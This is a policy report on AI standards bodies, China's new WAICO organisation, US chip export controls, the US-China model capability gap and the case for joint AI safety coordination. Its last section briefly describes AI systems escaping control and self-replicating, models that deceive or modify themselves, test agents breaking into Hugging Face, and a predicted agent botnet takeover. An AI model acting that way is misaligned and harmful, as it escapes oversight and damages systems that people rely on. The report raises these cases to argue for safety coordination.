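Counts of leadership posts would be more alarming if companies or governments could install their own people as working group chairs. In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) tested whether engineers win these posts because of their own record or their employer. They collected 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people at 3GPP and the IETF, covering 1994 to 2019.

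For each new chair of an existing group, the researchers compared the person chosen with everyone else who had attended in the previous year. Their model gives each candidate a score, *s*, based on characteristics such as experience, patents and employer. The chance that candidate *i* wins is exp(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) for all candidates. The researchers estimate the weight for each characteristic that best fits the actual choices.

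Experience mattered most in the selection of chairs. At 3GPP, each additional working-group meeting a person had attended in the past year multiplied the odds of selection by about 1.8, other things being equal. Employees of the twenty most active companies made up 52% of 3GPP attendees between 2014 and 2017 but held 82% of the chairs. However, chairs had attended about twice as many 3GPP meetings as the average participant and had more than three times as many recent patents. Working for one of the five most active companies (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) gave no clear advantage at 3GPP once these differences and each employer's level of involvement in standards work were taken into account.

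Able engineers may gravitate to large companies, which would distort the comparison. Baron and Kanevskaia therefore also followed people who changed employers, including those whose employer changed through a merger or spin-off. A merger gives engineers a new employer for reasons unrelated to their chances of becoming a chair. At 3GPP, the researchers again found no consistent benefit from having a leading employer. They did find one at the IETF, although the evidence from mergers alone was weak. This is surprising because IETF participants are supposed to speak only for themselves, while 3GPP participants openly represent companies. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's rules on balancing commercial interests may explain the difference.

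In their chapter *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, Baron and Kanevskaia found that Chinese participants held a smaller share of chair positions than of attendance at 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE group that writes Wi-Fi standards. Huawei was over-represented among chairs, but so were other large companies. They considered fears of a Chinese takeover of leadership "premature".

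These findings make it unlikely that Beijing could fill 3GPP's chairs simply by nominating loyal candidates. They do less to rule out a patient strategy, because a company can pay engineers to attend for years or hire people who already have the experience. Huawei had done both on a larger scale than any other company, and Baron and Kanevskaia expected its leadership role to grow. They studied how people become chairs, not what they do in the post, and their appointment data exclude the ITU, where the worries are greatest. Qualcomm and Intel, which have a stake in standards policy, were among the sponsors of Baron's research centre.

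Chinese participation has grown since these studies. Sheehan and Feldgoise used figures for 2021, when China took part in 668 ISO committees and held 69 secretariats, both well below Clingendael's counts for 2025. USSC found that China had become the most active participant across ISO and IEC together. This growth weakens any reassurance based on China's modest participation, but it isn't evidence that Chinese participants break rules more often or succeed when they do.

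### The risk of divided standards

Those who think the threat is overstated fear that a heavy-handed response could split the world's technology into incompatible systems. Mobile networks have split this way before, when American networks used one family of standards for 2G and 3G, Europe required another, and China promoted a third for 3G. ITIF also points to Japan, where standards used only at home encouraged local innovation but eventually did serious damage to the industry. A single global standard lets manufacturers spread development costs over many more customers, which lowers prices.

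ITIF argues that governments could revive such divisions by setting priorities for companies in standards bodies. Officials might choose an inferior technology, and China could respond with more bloc voting or by shifting its efforts to bodies of its own. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) likewise warned Washington against copying Beijing's attempt to gain technological leadership by influencing standards bodies, and recommended investing in American technology instead. The critics worry most about excluding China outright, which American and European standards experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise would probably destroy the international system.

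This is a prediction, and China could also divide standards without any American provocation. Exovera's CIRA thought China's own efforts might lead to separate standards in some emerging technologies. In the 2000s, China tried to establish its own alternatives to Wi-Fi and the DVD. Both failed, which suggests that a large home market doesn't guarantee a national standard's success. But China's technology companies are much stronger now and might find it easier to sustain a separate standard.

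The two camps disagree less about policy than their rhetoric suggests. Sheehan and Feldgoise want Washington to help small companies and civil society groups with travel and salary costs, extend research tax breaks to standards work, and speed up visas for foreign participants. They cite an estimate that a company spends more than $300,000 a year to keep one engineer on standards committees. The Biden administration's strategy also aimed to make participation easier. The camps mainly disagree over whether governments should tell companies which standards to pursue or try to keep Chinese companies out.

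## China's case for a larger role and for new institutions

The Chinese government regards its growing role in standards bodies as overdue, while both sides of the Western debate treat it as a possible problem. China argues that rich countries wrote the rules for earlier technologies before most of the world could take part, and that this should not happen again with AI. It has acted on this argument with a series of proposals since 2023 and, in July 2026, a new international organisation based in Shanghai.

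### The latecomer's argument

China's grievance began with patent royalties. China became the main manufacturer of the world's consumer electronics, but foreign companies owned most of the patents in the relevant standards, so Chinese factories had to pay royalties on the devices they built. China's failed alternative to the DVD was partly an attempt to escape such payments. The saying that first-tier companies make standards reflects the same experience.

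Chinese officials now make a broader version of the complaint. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised to help developing countries acquire AI and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI" (quoted in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). On this view, poor countries could again receive a technology late and on other people's terms, so AI governance has to include spreading AI through training, equipment and cheap models, as well as restraining it.

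Chinese officials also object to major countries monopolizing AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "is not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). The government wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, since every state has a seat there and developing countries are the majority. It also supports a principle of sovereignty, under which each state chooses its own path in AI and its own rules.

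The argument is persuasive about participation, because a country with no AI laboratory and nobody on the technical committees has little say over rules that will affect it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as reported in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

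The argument is less persuasive for China itself, which is no longer a latecomer in ISO or in 5G. China's interests also differ from those of the countries it claims to represent. A Zambian phone buyer gains nothing if royalties go to Huawei instead of Qualcomm, unless competition between the two companies lowers the phone's price.

### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In the text, which it submitted again to a UN commission in 2025, China describes AI governance as a task for all countries and gives development and security equal weight (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, two of the initiative's principles laid the groundwork for the later organisation, WAICO. These are respect for national sovereignty and the development of AI as a global public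 good under the UN framework (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*).

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning the skills, equipment and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. Basu (2026) writes in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that the resolution connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. Its adoption by consensus is good evidence that governments wanted help with AI, but weaker evidence that they shared China's wider views, because Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding and a government loses little by letting one pass. China and Zambia also co-chair a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which holds events such as seminars. Basu puts its membership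 at eighty countries and UN entities.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and name the UN as the "main channel" for governance. Li also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) but gave few details of how it would work. Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

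For almost a year, no other country publicly announced that it would join WAICO, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. But the general approach had support. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian political and security group, issued a declaration on AI cooperation in 2025. Its opening, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, names nine countries, all of which later signed the WAICO agreement. India belongs to the group but is not among the nine.

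Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Ten days earlier, the UN had opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first meeting of all its members dedicated to the subject. China's position is that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, which raises the question of why it would build an organisation outside the UN.

China officially says that WAICO and the UN have the same aims. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Lin cited the 2024 resolution as proof of China's commitment to the UN framework. Basu expects China to use WAICO more tactically, by building agreement among its members and then coordinating their positions at the UN. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes two readings of WAICO.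 In the first, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN produces anything binding. In the second, WAICO will do much the same work as the fund for AI skills, data and computing that Guterres has proposed. Graylin, who attended the conference, thinks the first reading is right about intent and the second about substance, and he favours engagement over a boycott.

These readings are compatible. A training programme can be useful to Laos and also make Laotian diplomats more sympathetic to Beijing. American and European aid programmes have long won sympathy for their sponsors in the same way.

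### What the founding agreement provides

The fullest legal analysis of the agreement comes from Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Article 2 sets out WAICO's purposes, which are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap in access and address risks together. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions:

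- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
- cooperating on capacity-building
- aligning and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- supporting joint research and open-source software
- promoting global governance that converges with the UN process
- working with other international organisations

WAICO's two organs are a Council of its members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects its own chair, approves new members and can create subsidiary bodies and working groups. It can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. WAICO had not yet settled its leadership when SESEC described the organisation.

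Decisions normally require consensus. If members cannot reach it after every effort, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With the 29 original signatories, 20 would make a quorum and 14 of those could carry a decision. No member, including China, has a veto, so an objecting state is in a weaker position than at the ITU, where a single delegation can block a standard with policy effects.

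China may gain more influence from its money than from its vote. Members will pay annual contributions according to their class, a system modelled on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. This safeguard is sensible, but it will be hard to apply if China, the host country, pays for most of the programmes that members joined to get.

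The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that if it stayed at three members, two would make a quorum and, if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China was the first country to ratify, which left the agreement two ratifications short. Members can leave on at least a year's notice.

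### Can WAICO set technical standards?

Article 3 does not list writing standards as a function. The closest function it lists is to "align and coordinate" them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, describes this as "harmonizing technical standards". Members could do this without drafting anything, by adopting the same ISO and IEC standards, accepting each other's test results, or agreeing on how to vote in SC 42.

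They could also write their own specification, because the Council can set up a working group to do so. It would have to build the expert committees, drafting stages and patent rules that older bodies already have. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, but he cites no article that obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. Without such a duty, a WAICO standard would be voluntary, like most standards.

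A WAICO standard might still have some use in trade disputes. Because WAICO is open to all states, its members could claim that it counts as an international standards body, then use its specifications to protect their home markets through the loophole in world trade law. Foreign governments would probably reply that a body so dependent on one country fails the impartiality test. Nobody can judge how strong either claim is until WAICO publishes something.

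### Members and absentees

SESEC lists the 29 founders and eight countries that signed at the end of July.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
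| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the dates of the later signatures. By 9 November Guo counted 38 founding members but did not name the latest. A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. China alone has more than a third of that population.

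The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU member states have not signed. India's absence is the most awkward, because the organisation claims to answer the call of the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A commentary published by Ludovika, a Hungarian university, suggests that India stayed out partly because Pakistan is a member and has close military ties with China. Thailand was not among the 37 either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference in Shanghai.

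### The charge that China is exporting state control

Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and that, like any leading power, it wants other countries' rules to resemble its own. In his account, diplomacy at the UN makes this approach respectable, while exports and training give China practical influence over the technology. He gives the example of a Chinese language model that censors material on the right to protest wherever someone runs it.

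Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, makes a related criticism in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak institute. In his view, the Chinese version of sovereignty amounts in practice to "deference to state control of information" and favours forums where only governments decide over those where companies and civil society groups take part. He thinks WAICO can matter without replacing any existing body, by training officials and building networks until Chinese practice looks normal, after which members can promote it elsewhere.

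China's own regulation gives some support for this. Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" there mainly means security and control of information. Chatham House says that when Chinese officials call for AI to remain under human control, they effectively mean control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A WAICO guideline on safe AI could therefore include rules about political content that a Western engineer would not regard as safety rules.

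It is harder to show that China causes censorship abroad. Basu acknowledges that internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread in democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as in authoritarian states, mainly for domestic reasons. China may provide such governments with tools and diplomatic cover for what they already wanted to do. The example of the censoring model is also limited, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. A skilled user can remove some of the restrictions, though most users will probably keep the version they are given.

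The Chinese government replies by appealing to sovereignty and openness. Any state may apply to join WAICO, each member may develop AI in line with its own circumstances, and the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Officials therefore deny imposing a model on anyone. This is a fair answer to the claim that members must copy Chinese law, since nothing in WAICO's listed functions requires it. It is a poor answer to Caster, who objects to what governments do to their own citizens, because a rule that lets each state choose its own controls protects censors in Belarus as fully as it protects small countries from US or Chinese pressure.

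Possible Chinese limits on foreign access to AI models weaken the monopoly argument. Much of WAICO's appeal depends on cheap Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out just before the July conference. Chatham House and Graylin both cite press reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, although laboratory leaders told visitors to the conference that they had felt no pressure to close their models. If Beijing imposes such limits, developing countries will depend on its decisions in much the way that Xi warned them about.

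### What joining says about a country's technology choices

Writing in May 2026, Basu found that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively and attended Chinese seminars without explicitly endorsing Beijing's diplomatic programme or its proposed institutions. Dozens of governments have since signed up to one of those institutions. But his main point was that using a country's products is different from accepting its political vision, and the same is true of joining its institutions. Many of these governments want to deal with China, the EU and the United States at once. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group hosted by the OECD whose members include the United States.

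The benefits give governments plenty of reason to join WAICO, whatever they think of Chinese rules. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. A thousand training places a year is few for the whole developing world, but membership may help a country get more of them. Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office, according to Caixin Global (2026). Veronika Blablová, a contributor to the CEIAS collection, thinks WAICO so far looks mostly like a container for projects China was already running with individual countries.

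Signing is therefore reasonable evidence that a government wants Chinese help, or at least good relations with Beijing. It doesn't show that the country's ministries will buy Chinese models, its telecoms operators will choose Huawei, or its regulators will adopt Chinese standards. Even if members bought much more Chinese technology than non-members, it would be hard to tell whether membership was the cause, because countries that already rely on Chinese technology have more reason to join. Serbia, for example, had substantial Chinese investment long before it signed.

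A country that stays out of WAICO may still adopt Chinese norms. Blablová suggests that norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents, and a company can download a Chinese model whether or not its government belongs to WAICO. Alibaba's Qwen models had reached nearly a billion downloads by August 2026. To test whether membership has any effect, researchers would need to compare how procurement rules, contracts and adopted standards changed in member countries after they joined with how they changed in similar countries that stayed out.

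## The case for staying ahead of China in AI

China offers other governments training, cheap models and a seat in a new organisation, while the Trump administration tries to keep American AI better than China's and sell it as widely as possible. The White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had already said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

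### What a lead could buy

A leader in AI can set market standards without winning a vote in any standards committee. If ministries and companies abroad build on American chips and models, later suppliers have to make products that work with what those customers already own. For example, programmers have written so much code for Nvidia's CUDA software that competitors struggle to sell even good chips. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) includes the hope that open-weight models "founded on American values" could become global standards in some areas of business and research. In a statement that the White House (2025) released with the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology".

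A lead could also protect against misuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In theory, a defender with the stronger model finds the flaws in its software before an attacker with a weaker one does. But this helps only those who have access to the better model and install the patches in time. The claim that a lead would deter attacks is more ambitious, because a rival has to believe that the leader would identify an attack and respond with something worse. That might restrain Beijing, but it would do little to stop a criminal who downloads an open-weight model.

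The Action Plan expected the risks in American models to be a preview of what adversaries would soon possess. If the United States stays ahead, testing its most advanced models therefore also gives the government some months' warning of what others will be able to do.

### Keeping the lead or spending it

The safety argument for a lead is that it gives the leader time to be careful. Its best-known advocate outside government is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to "pace" AI, meaning to slow its development deliberately. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei arguing for the biggest lead democracies can get, because it would provide "the breathing room we need" to slow down well. On this view, American companies with a seven-month lead could use six months for testing and still be a month ahead, provided Chinese companies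 did not speed up.

Rubio and the White House treat staying ahead as closer to an end in itself, because they expect prosperity and military security to follow from it. On this view, there is little reason ever to give up any of the lead. Both camps can support the same chip controls, so their disagreement is hard to see until somebody proposes slowing AI development.

Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and their policies implied that more was always better. Amodei's version has the same serious weakness, because without a target lead set in advance, a plan to get ahead first and be careful later can postpone caution indefinitely.

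### Selling AI and restricting chips

Under the Action Plan, the Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" exports, which combine hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Other agencies would help arrange the deals. Trump signed an order promoting these exports when the White House released the plan. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described this as a marked change from the Biden administration, which had relied heavily on chip restrictions and provoked a backlash from allies.

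The restrictions continued all the same:

- In October 2022 and October 2023 the Commerce Department limited China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own, with military uses as the stated concern, according to its export-control bureau, BIS.
- In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) explains.
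- In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The government never enforced it.
- On 16 November 2026 it repealed that rule and moved against remote access, the practice of renting computing power from a data centre abroad.

Remote access had been an obvious gap, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still train a model on the same chip in Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800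 units, so the limit is about 750 such chips. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure. Leading developers train on clusters more than a hundred times that size.

The rule also covers chips already installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit, it needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres must check who ultimately owns their customers, and if a client refuses to provide this information, the supplier must assume the client is restricted, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

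The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which came out a week after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. According to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the executive had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Washington still allows Chinese companies to buy the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, under licence, although Bessent said they had ordered few because China was building its own chip industry.

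It is hard to combine exporting AI with controlling chips. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology (ANI, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). The next day's rule required licences for many advanced chips going to two of those partners, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It also threatened to disrupt production for chip designers in a third, Israel (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The licence requirement also covers Thailand, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which all joined WAICO in July. In August the White House was reportedly drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese camps in AI (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). Governments may not choose the American camp now that they have learned Washington can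 restrict the use of chips they already own.

### How large the lead is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Researchers usually estimate the gap by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's test scores. The result depends on which tests they use and which models they compare.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of model *i* solving task *j* is 1/(1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ)). This puts models on one scale even if they were not all given the same tests. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In April 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of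 solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times DeepSeek's odds. Epoch AI, a research group, also combines many tests into one index.

| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026, general ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight and closed models from January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

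The last row is not strictly a comparison of countries, but Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

Test selection alone can change the estimated gap by half a year. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own list beforehand and included tests that no developer could have trained on. DeepSeek almost matched GPT-5.5 in a mathematics competition, with 97% against 100%, but scored 44% against 78% on an unpublished test of translating programs between languages. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one. The agenda is a reason for some caution about the trend, but it does not account for the program-translation result.

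Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, caused more alarm. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Both results can be right, because a model can make web pages that people like as much as an American competitor's and still be much worse at long, difficult tasks.

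Even in hacking, though, the lead is not large. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the lag for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, in the upper part of that range. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

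These estimates probably understate the American lead because they date models by public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this. Months are also an imperfect measure, because if progress speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing difference in ability.

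### China as an argument against regulation

Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian countries, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Five months later, the Action Plan applied the same thinking about regulation at home, telling federal agencies to consider a US state's AI rules when awarding AI funding and to limit the money where those rules might make it less effective.

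Speaking in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of "SI", short for superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. The day before Trump spoke, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of such governance an "enormous risk". Trump evidently does not object to every agreement, since he and Xi agreed on the same trip that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

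The argument for staying ahead of China is hard to refute because people can make it whatever the size of the gap. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. When Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap, he again concluded that the country could not afford to slow down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. If the lead had grown instead, he could have credited light regulation.

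Qian adds that when the test results look reassuring, people point to something else that China has more of, such as electricity. More electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack, and although China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Despite claims about talent returning to China, of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

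Regulation might also shrink the American lead less than Sacks assumes, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That alone should put them 13 months ahead, but distillation erases about half of that lead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. An American company that gave up half its computing power would therefore lose about that much of its lead. If American companies only delayed releasing their models, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy.

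This argument is a good answer to the claim that every month of caution shortens the American lead over China by a month. It is weaker as a forecast, because the evidence on distillation is thin. American companies are also trying to prevent copying. If they succeed, their lead should grow, but delaying American releases would no longer slow Chinese progress, which would depend less on them.

### China's own rules

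China had binding national rules for chatbots before the United States did, although some opponents of regulation assume that Chinese developers face no comparable restrictions. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to use lawfully obtained training data, prevent prohibited content and uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A supporting technical document calls for testing with at least 2,000 questions and lists political content first among the risks.

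Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Users must be able to see or hear one label, and the file's metadata must contain another. A mandatory national standard specifies the format.

China's AI rules restrict what a chatbot may tell the public much more than how powerful a model may become. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking them. Xi has called for early-warning and emergency-response systems in a speech, but that does not bind companies. By contrast, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but does not regulate political content.

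China does regulate AI, though it is largely true that its law does little to slow the most advanced research. Chinese companies narrowed the gap in hacking ability while having to pass censorship checks that no American company faces, which is some evidence that a country can impose real obligations before release and still compete. American chip controls have almost certainly held those companies back more than Chinese law has.

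### Exporting products while leaving forums

Critics object that the United States can't write the world's rules by selling products if it leaves the forums where governments discuss those rules. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber defences, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. In autumn 2025 he had also skipped the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea, where Xi promoted WAICO, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

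Neither of the two cyber groups writes technical standards, so the United States lost no vote on a specification by leaving them. It remains active in the ITU, and its companies remain in 3GPP. But it gave up a way to train foreign officials and build coalitions, which is much of what WAICO offers.

Supporters of the export policy reply that widespread use sets standards, whatever diplomats agree. The history of market standards gives them a fair case, but if they are right, China is setting some standards too, because its models are spreading. 80,000 Hours reports that free downloads have made these models popular worldwide, including in the United States. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, built its own model on top of one, according to The Decoder. Chinese models are also far cheaper to use than American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just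 4 months behind*.

80,000 Hours, however, puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It is also unclear whether a popular model gives a country a lasting advantage, because developers can switch models fairly easily. Code written for CUDA, by contrast, ties them to Nvidia's chips, which many Chinese models also run on. The US is therefore strongest in hardware, but Washington restricts sales of its chips, which gives Chinese developers more reason to write their software for Huawei's instead.

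## The case for coordinating with China on AI safety

An American lead in AI would not protect Americans from a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory, and people in China are just as vulnerable to American accidents. A contagious disease designed with an AI model's help would cross borders whichever country built the model, and so would an AI system that escaped its developer's control and copied itself across the internet. The Toda Peace Institute, a Japanese research organisation, argues in *The limits of a coalition of democracies* that such risks need rules that apply beyond a group of friendly states.

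### Why each country gains from the other's caution

Suppose that American and Chinese developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would hurt both countries equally, and that the two chances are independent. The combined risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If American developers cut their own risk to 1% and Chinese developers change nothing, the total falls only to about 11%. Eliminating the remaining American risk would then bring the total to 10%, while halving the Chinese risk instead would bring it to about 6%. As one country reduces its own risk, a larger share of the risk it still faces comes from the other.

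This argument applies only to harms that both countries would suffer, so it gives Washington no reason to help Beijing with surveillance systems or military drones. Each country may also hope that the other will take on the burden of being careful, a problem studied in formal models of races.

Specialists in both countries have described risks of this kind. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and technical experts. Computer scientists at Peking University warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements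 that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that these worries exist in both countries but not how common they are.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An attack on that scale would almost certainly affect computers in China too.

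### From exchanging knowledge to limiting pace

Proposals for coordination differ greatly in what they require of the two governments:

- Exchanging safety knowledge means that researchers or officials tell each other how they test, monitor and secure AI systems. Nobody promises to change anything, so nobody can cheat, but one side might learn something that helps it build stronger systems.
- Agreed testing or incident rules would commit both countries to look for certain dangers before releasing a model, or to warn each other when something goes wrong. Each would need some way of telling whether the other complied.
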